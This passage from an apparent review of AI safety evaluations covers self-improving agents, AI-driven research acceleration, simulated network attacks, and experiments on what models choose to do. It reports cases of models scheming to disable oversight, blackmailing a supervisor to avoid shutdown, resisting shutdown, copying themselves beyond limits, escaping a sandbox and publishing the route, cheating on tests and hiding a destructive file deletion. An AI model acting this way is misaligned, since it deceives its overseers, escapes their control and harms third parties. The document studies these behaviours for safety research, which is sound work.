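The success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50% over many rounds. The archive matters because a low-scoring agent may still contain an idea that helps a later version. The experiment treats programming skill and skill at self-improvement as closely related, since an agent improves itself by editing code.

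*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several related designs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to develop based on how well their whole line of descendants performs. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a problem, so it doesn't need a separate period of evolution. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), earlier systems were limited because they usually based each change on one agent's failure at one task. Its agents compare evidence across tasks and family lines before editing their code, which helps them find more general improvements to how they work.

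These agents improve their scaffolds but not the underlying model. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents also can't change the procedure that picks parents and runs the tests. Another system, Dream-RSI, by contrast, improves its strategy for exploring possible solutions and leaves the coding agent unchanged, according to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026). Even extensive editing of this kind may not give a model knowledge it lacks, so these experiments are far from the rapid, open-ended self-improvement that worries safety researchers.

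They do weaken the inability argument, though, because an agent that can rebuild its own scaffold might gain a dangerous ability after its tests. Testing a model with a poor scaffold may therefore reveal little about what it could do after a few weeks of improving its own tools. Selecting versions by score also risks reward hacking, because a version that cheats on the test may have more descendants than one that works honestly.

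### AI doing AI research

An AI system that could design and train a better model would face fewer limits, since its successor would have new weights as well as better tools. Evaluators first tested parts of this work. METR's RE-Bench contains engineering problems from AI research, such as making a program run faster or finding the best way to use a small amount of computing power for training. On four of its five public problems, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts. Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, succeeded in 86% to 100%, according to METR. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks.

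RE-Bench rewards a model for improving a number that a computer can check. A researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking, and that judgment is harder to test. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at these tasks, however. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

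Before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, METR had ten business days to test it on five tasks. One was a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Anthropic published METR's summary in the model's system card, and could review and edit it before METR approved it. METR (2026) says its work was not meant to verify compliance with any of the company's thresholds.

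In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or release a system. OpenAI also warns that writing code faster and running more experiments won't speed up research by the same amount, because other parts of the work can hold it back.

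The most detailed outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

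This estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

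METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is very close to Anthropic's research threshold, which depends on a doubling. Both figures are uncertain, and a small error in either could mean the company is past the threshold.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The report's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the report that one indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

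METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its review of the February report, METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. By the autumn, that possibility was the main subject of the assessment.

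Readers can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and share its overall conclusions about risk, but much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. That finding is important if true, but outsiders can't tell how easily the same evidence could support a different conclusion.

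### What a long horizon can warn of

A short time horizon is good evidence for an inability argument. An agent that loses track of its work after a few minutes can't run a business, maintain copies of itself or deceive its operators for weeks, whatever its goals are. Longer horizons remove that evidence, and longer tasks also leave more decisions to the agent. A one-minute task may only require a few lines of code, but on a week-long task the agent has to set its own intermediate goals, find resources and get past obstacles that nobody foresaw. Theorists expect instrumental goals to matter in those situations.

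METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that, in some economic models, automating AI research would compress many years of progress into months. Reassuring test results could then be out of date within months. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which forecasts advanced AI development, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

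But a model with a long horizon on METR's tasks may still be poor at pursuing a goal in the outside world. In the test, it has clear instructions and a fixed environment, and nobody tries to stop it. An agent trying to stay online against its operators' wishes would have to judge for itself whether a plan was working, often with no reliable feedback, while people looked for it. Naam's comparison suggests that messy conditions can greatly shorten a model's horizon even without an opponent.

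METR's tasks also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model with a 40-hour horizon in software might not be able to spend a week winning the trust of a bank's staff. This limitation is less reassuring for harms an agent could cause entirely through computers, because those harms require the skills METR tests.

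The greatest weakness of a time horizon is that it doesn't measure motive. METR gives the agent its goal, so even a very long horizon wouldn't show that a model would choose its own goals or go beyond its instructions. OpenAI tested what models do when a task is difficult or impossible. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. A developer who tracked only task length would have expected Astra to be the more worrying model.

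## Tests of attacks on networks and infrastructure

An AI system that took control of a power station or a water supply would most likely do so by breaking into the computers that run it. Nobody can safely test this on a real power station, so evaluators use cyber ranges, which AISI's *Incident Report* describes as "controlled, simulated networks that mimic real-world systems". An agent starts at one point on the network and has to complete a chain of steps to reach a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data.

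AISI used to rely on capture-the-flag puzzles, each of which tests one or two hacking skills. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and poorly represented how defenders monitor a network. No model could solve any of the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73% of them. A real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines, and an agent that is good at each step may still fail to carry out the whole sequence.

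The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, warned in *Cyber chief* in November 2026 that the country faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. An agent would need much the same skills to carry out such an attack on a criminal's orders or on its own initiative, so cyber ranges are relevant to both cases.

### A company network and a cooling tower

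AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that operates physical machinery. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

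AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives the newest figures for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on these two ranges. Each model had ten attempts at each range.

| Model | The Last Ones: full completions | Cooling Tower: full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (April 2026) | 3 | 0 |
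| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May 2026) | 6 | 3 |

Counting only full completions makes progress look more sudden than it was. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but it completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, while the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. Three of the Mythos Preview runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. As in the replication tests, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase the number of full completions.

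Ten attempts are too few for precise success rates. Six completions are compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 88%, and three with about 7% to 65%, so luck could explain some of the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview. But the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which suggests that it was better. AISI concluded that its estimates of the best systems' abilities can change noticeably with later versions of the same model. A developer that tests an early version and releases a later one may therefore underestimate the released model's abilities.

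The early failures on Cooling Tower are weak evidence about whether models could operate industrial machinery, because the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network that an attacker has to cross first. So did GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Within weeks, it was clear that infrastructure was not beyond the models' abilities.

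### The effect of a larger computing budget

AISI limited each attempt at these ranges to 100 million tokens, counting the text a model reads and writes. The limit matters more for newer models. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes an AISI chart in which older models such as GPT-4o soon stop making progress on The Last Ones, while the newest ones improve rapidly after the first million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to get further with more tokens.

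A test with a small token budget can therefore miss much of what a new model can do, even if the same budget was enough for an older one. A full 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time. If an agent outside a test obtained more computing power, it might become better at breaking into networks without any change to the model.

AISI also estimates time horizons for cybersecurity, using short, separate tasks and requiring 80% reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February it had revised that to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

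AISI limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task to get these figures, because without a cap the best models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview always solved the six longest tasks, which would take an expert eight to 12 hours. As in METR's tests of software tasks, the models had reached the limit of what the test could measure.

### A better-protected network

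The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are weakly defended, and their designers planted the flaws that an attacker needs. AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security and no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). An American security company helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its design.

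GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested in June, failed every time. The two successful models received an objective but no hints about how to reach it, and had to do original security research. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges.

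The attacks also became faster and cheaper, with the median falling from 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

The jump from no successes to all successes probably exaggerates how abruptly the underlying ability changed, because a model's score on a single range can go from 0% to 100% when the model becomes just good enough to complete it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that involve real systems and vary in difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%), a large improvement that still left most of the challenges unsolved.

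Zero Energy was also easier than AISI intended. A network configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position. AISI had to turn off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. However, Zorz reports that AISI thought a better scaffold, a bigger budget or human guidance could each have improved the results. The NCSC responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

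### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw in a system and then exploit it by turning it into a working attack. Anthropic described a leap in both skills when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found much better support for the claim about exploiting flaws than for the claim about finding them.

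Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of them measure how well models exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they looked at an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks.

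The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them.

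Epoch AI mentions one case that supports this explanation. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. In general, however, Mythos Preview seems to raise fewer false alarms than its predecessors and to be better at identifying which flaws are serious. This could matter because people have to check each report.

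For an agent acting alone, exploiting flaws may matter more than discovering them. Many organisations are slow to fix publicly known flaws, so an agent that can quickly turn these into working attacks doesn't need to discover new ones. Criminals already take advantage of this delay. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that none of them involved new flaws.

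### How soon open-weight models catch up

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, so it matters how soon such models reach a given level of capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that they were four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave an estimate in October 2026 towards the top of AISI's July range.

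GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, on separate tasks, but its lag was longer on cyber ranges. On the range The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, finishing at about the level of the older Opus 4.5. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. GLM-5.2 was cheaper, at about $46 for a full run. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model, cost $1.19.

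AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compares a Chinese model, whose weights became public in November, with one that Anthropic released in June. They performed about equally on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones, though neither completed AISI's hardest range. The lag for open-weight models had therefore stayed at roughly five months while the level of ability rose. An agent running on such a model could use these skills to copy itself onto the machines it broke into, as Palisade's agents did.

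### Defenders, machinery and motive

On the two older ranges, nobody tried to stop the agent, and it was not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff to respond. The faster model took a median of 15.4 hours on Zorz, which would have given a company time to notice the intrusion and disconnect the affected machines. The agents had little reason to avoid detection, though, and might have been harder to detect if the test had required stealth. These results don't show whether an agent could keep control of a network while people tried to take it back, which would matter most in a loss of control.

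An agent attacking a real plant would usually also face safety devices that don't depend on the main control system, such as valves that open by themselves when the pressure gets too high, and staff who can shut equipment down by hand. An agent that solves Cooling Tower has completed an attack on a simulated control system, but it hasn't shown that it could get past these protections, cause lasting damage or run a power grid for its own purposes. The tests are better evidence of whether an agent could disrupt a plant for a few hours, which would require much less.

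Like the replication tests, cyber ranges don't test motive, because the testers instruct the model to attack. For Zero Energy, they also turned off the safeguards that would normally make the model refuse. The instructions don't guarantee that agents will stay inside the range, though. During an AISI test in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a secured sandbox and find a way to send a message to the researcher in charge. The model escaped, gained access to the internet and sent the message. It then posted details of its escape on several obscure but public websites, although nobody had asked it to.

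The escape is evidence of capability, since the model was following instructions, while the posts are evidence of propensity, although a single case can't show how often a model would do something like this. The posts seem to have been an attempt to prove that the model had succeeded, so they don't suggest it had a goal of its own. But publishing a way out of a sandbox could help other people or agents escape, and Anthropic couldn't identify any wish on the model's part to cause harm.

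## Experiments on what models choose to do

Researchers test propensity by giving a model an ordinary goal and an opportunity to exceed its instructions, such as a password left in a file, a shutdown script it can edit or an email containing an embarrassing secret. They run the scenario many times and count how often the model takes the opportunity. In the tests of hacking and replication, by contrast, they told the model to do something dangerous and measured how far it got.

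How often a model misbehaves in these tests depends heavily on how the testers write the scenario. Misbehaviour can become more common if the goal is forcefully worded or the plot leaves the model only one way to solve its problem. A model may also behave better if it recognises the test. The most informative experiments therefore change one detail at a time and compare the results.

### Scheming and blackmail

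In December 2024, Apollo Research published *Frontier models are capable of in-context scheming* (Meinke and colleagues). Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a goal that people did not intend. In one scenario, Apollo gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it to achieve this at all costs. The model then learned that its developers wanted something different, and that it could pursue its assigned goal by disabling an oversight mechanism. Five leading models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, schemed in at least some of Apollo's scenarios.

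OpenAI reported in its o1 system card that the model tried to disable the oversight mechanism in 5% of runs when Apollo strongly urged it to pursue its goal, but in fewer than 1% when Apollo did not.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI, 2025) objects to much of this research. It compares the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which trainers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. If a model is told to pursue one goal at all costs and then learns of a conflicting one, it has to disobey someone. The paper suggests testing the same conflict in a harmless story, for example by telling a model to recommend one dessert and then letting it learn that another is better. If the model wavers over the dessert, then wavering over an oversight mechanism is weak evidence of a hidden goal.

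They also complain that anecdotes lose their context. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and lied to the worker by claiming to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing for the model.

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025). *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Claude read a fictional company's emails, from which it could work out that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, and Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest blackmail rate, at 96% each.

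This doesn't mean that either model would blackmail most people who tried to replace it. As Summerfield and colleagues point out, Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to crime.

The actor comparison is less reassuring when an agent has real tools, because a model that is only playing a blackmailer still sends the email. Real employers also give conflicting or overly emphatic instructions, so a test that includes them isn't necessarily unrealistic.

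Some evidence also comes from outside staged scenarios. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild, described in *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, lists 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. The largest category is overeagerness, at 43%, while unauthorised access makes up 6.6%. The site rates 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. But nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them. We also can't calculate how often agents misbehave, because we don't know how many jobs they did in total.

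At least one newer model did better in tests built to tempt it to undermine oversight. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google's model did not sabotage safety monitoring in such tests. In rare cases during training, however, it tried to game its grading.

### Refusing to shut down

In 2025, Palisade Research gave 13 models a list of maths problems. After solving one, a model ran a command to get the next. Partway through, Palisade warned the model that the next use of the command would shut it down. If the model still managed to answer later problems, Palisade counted this as resistance. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

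These models had instructions to solve the problems, and nobody had told them that shutting down was more important. When Palisade told them to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance rate was still 67% when Palisade explained that the models should allow the shutdown even if it interrupted their work. It fell to 2% only when Palisade said that this instruction took priority over all others.

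Researchers at Google DeepMind clarified the strengthened instructions further by telling three leading models how to shut themselves down, which was to carry on and ask for the next task, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers said the reason for the shutdown was to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. If the models had valued their own survival, this news should have made them resist more.

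The models were most likely trying to finish their work. This is still the kind of instrumental reason for staying on that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but a clear instruction overrode it in most of these models.

Thorstad adds that Palisade studied a single task in which resistance did no significant harm, and that the problem lay largely with Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other 12 models might even count as evidence against widespread resistance. This seems too generous, because o3 and GPT-5 resisted almost every time until Palisade gave them clear instructions, and an operator can't foresee every situation in which an agent will need such instructions.

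### Copying without being asked

In most replication tests, researchers tell agents to copy themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, instead gave agents work in which copying might be useful. They tested 21 models, counting some twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. Each agent ran a service on a computer cluster and had ten trials in each of two settings.

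In the first setting, requests piled up and the agent had to bring its workload back to a healthy level. Adding copies of itself is a normal way to do this, and three were enough, so Zhang and colleagues counted how often an agent made more than it needed. In the second setting, an automated process kept removing the agent's copies, and the agent had to keep the service available.

| Model | Too many copies under heavy load | Too many copies when its copies were disappearing |
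|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 0% |

In the first setting, Claude Sonnet 4 looked like one of the safest models and Qwen-2.5-72b like one of the most dangerous. In the second, the order was reversed. Ten trials are enough to show that differences this large are not luck, so a single scenario can't measure a model's general tendency to replicate.

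Zhang and colleagues conclude that a threat to an agent's survival can trigger aggressive replication. However, in the second setting, the agent's instructions included a primary mission of keeping its service continuously available, and making spare copies was a clumsy way to follow them. Agents using closed models copied only their own software and settings, and every copy still depended on a model run by the developer.

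In a variation on the first setting, Zhang and colleagues told agents that they were not permitted to use or interfere with any of the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in two trials instead of nine, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself altogether. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but their table shows that Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in all ten trials, though never more than the task required. The agents that still copied themselves exceeded an explicit limit, but that limit also ruled out the obvious way of doing the job, so this is another case of conflicting instructions.

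Zhang and colleagues then warned agents that they would be shut down and replaced if they failed. With this warning, o4-mini copied itself in three of ten trials instead of two, and in two of those three it made too many copies. They interpret this as a tendency to disregard limits when survival is at stake. However, one extra trial in ten could easily be chance, and the Claude models did not copy themselves more often after the warning.

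Zhang and colleagues defend their simplified scenarios by comparing them to crash tests. They add that many individual developers give agents direct control of a cluster without the approval systems a large company would have. They mention one user whose misconfigured agent kept adding copies indefinitely.

### Whether more capable models misbehave more

If misbehaviour grew steadily with capability, a developer could look for the level at which it became intolerable. Chen, Fang and colleagues come close to claiming such steady growth in their survey *AI Deception* (2025). They argue that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably engage in deceptive behaviors" when circumstances trigger them, and that nobody can remove deception without damaging a model's intelligence.

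Some results fit this. The three most capable models Palisade tested resisted shutdown the most. In Zhang and colleagues' first setting, the Qwen-2.5 model with 7 billion parameters never made too many copies of itself, while the 32-billion model did so in 20% of trials and the 72-billion model in every trial. But the smallest model never managed to copy itself at all, so its result isn't evidence of how it would behave if it could. Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in every trial without ever making too many copies, so whether a model made too many depended on something besides its ability to copy itself.

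Chen and colleagues partly allow for this, since they also require an incentive, which usually comes from training, and a trigger in the situation. These conditions make "inevitably" a weaker claim than it seems. A developer might train the incentive away, and a more capable model could then behave better than a less capable one.

The most extensive evidence concerns reward hacking, because testers can count it in ordinary work. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), AISI used an automated monitor to check its own hacking tests for actions that were out of scope or against the rules. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target or probing the testing software for answers. AISI found no clear trend with capability and suggested that training methods explained much of the difference between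 models. The monitor may have missed cases, so the true rates could be higher.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a comparison of 20 models. It covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The table also includes figures from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

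| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable public models, so these results don't fit well with the idea that cheating rises steadily with capability. They also don't show that capability makes models honest, because a stronger model may have less need to cheat on a task it can do properly, and its developer may have done more to prevent cheating. OpenAI's record suggests that the tendency to cheat can change quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating interfered with METR's measurements in June, but by December OpenAI's models had the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's comparison.

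Even a low rate adds up. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of jobs and each job is independent, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 jobs is

1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 55%.

Cheating is also different from seeking power. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, which Faisal describes, the agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. This was careless and possibly damaging, but it gave the agent no money, access or protection from shutdown. A model might take such shortcuts constantly without ever trying to increase its influence.

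The two could still be related. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the view that petty cheating is a warning about what a model would do when more was at stake. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. So a high cheating rate is a reason to investigate a model further, but it doesn't measure how likely the model is to escape human control.

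### Whether models know they are cheating

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether models cheat because they misunderstand the rules. It gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Another set of instructions told them to solve the task legitimately and not to search the internet for the solution. The strictest set also listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

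Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions. Much of it therefore depended on the instructions, which supports the objection that they were ambiguous. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating after an explicit ban, and the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more when told not to, though some of those increases may be chance because each model had only 23 tasks per set of instructions.

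When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time and often said that the rules allowed it. Some of this may have been honest misunderstanding, but in other cases a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and went ahead anyway.

These cases are hard to count reliably because both human reviewers and AI monitors make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids many of these mistakes by planting shortcuts in a set of programming tasks, so that software can detect whether an agent has used one. But planted shortcuts may be easier or more tempting than those in real work, so the measured rate is still specific to these tasks.

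### Consistent goals or erratic mistakes

A cheating rate doesn't show whether a model keeps pursuing the same wrong goal or behaves unpredictably. Theories of power-seeking are mainly about models that keep pursuing the same goal. An agent that wants more access one day but not the next is unlikely to carry out a long plan against its operators.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same question at least 30 times. They divided the errors into bias, the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, the part that changes:

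error = bias² + variance.

They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. A value of 0 means the model always makes the same mistakes, while a value near 1 means its mistakes are almost entirely inconsistent.

Suppose two agents each write a program many times, and the program has to pass two tests. One agent always passes the first test and always fails the second. The other passes each test half the time, at random. Both fail half their tests, but the first agent has an incoherence of 0 and the second 0.5. The first agent's failures suggest a fixed flaw, while the second's look more like accidents.

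Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were equally or less coherent, though this trend was noisy.

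An agent's measured incoherence can rise as the agent improves. If an agent passes a single test with probability q, its error is 1 − q and its variance is q(1 − q), so its incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is q. An agent that improves from a 50% pass rate to 90% therefore goes from an incoherence of 0.5 to 0.9, even though its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

This can't explain everything that Hägele and colleagues found. They also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The success rates were similar, but the errors in the longer attempts were much more inconsistent. That is good evidence that models tend to lose consistency as they work, at least on tasks like these.

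They conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Inconsistency would handicap a system trying to take control more than one that could do great damage with a single action. Averaging several answers makes a model more consistent, but an agent can't average actions it can't undo, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

The tasks all had a right answer that the models' training broadly encouraged. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors will dominate as models improve. In reward hacking, for example, a capable model may become very reliable at getting a high score in a way nobody wanted. Their results therefore give some reason to doubt that a coherent desire for power will appear by itself as models grow, but less reason to doubt that training could produce one.

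### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most of these experiments test one agent at a time, although companies increasingly run agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. The agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions, and Vaid varied its contents.

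When the record was empty and agents knew only that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents also copied rejected cheats when Vaid changed only the label, which is harder to explain as agents learning what the rules allowed. When an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

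The effect also carried over to new work. Among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when given a different problem and an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had previously seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents produced a similar outbreak. The agents were told to prove mathematical statements without cheating, but one found a flaw in the automatic checker, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The system saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found fake proofs. The technology site tbreak reports that after 37 genuine solutions, the agents "solved" the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes.

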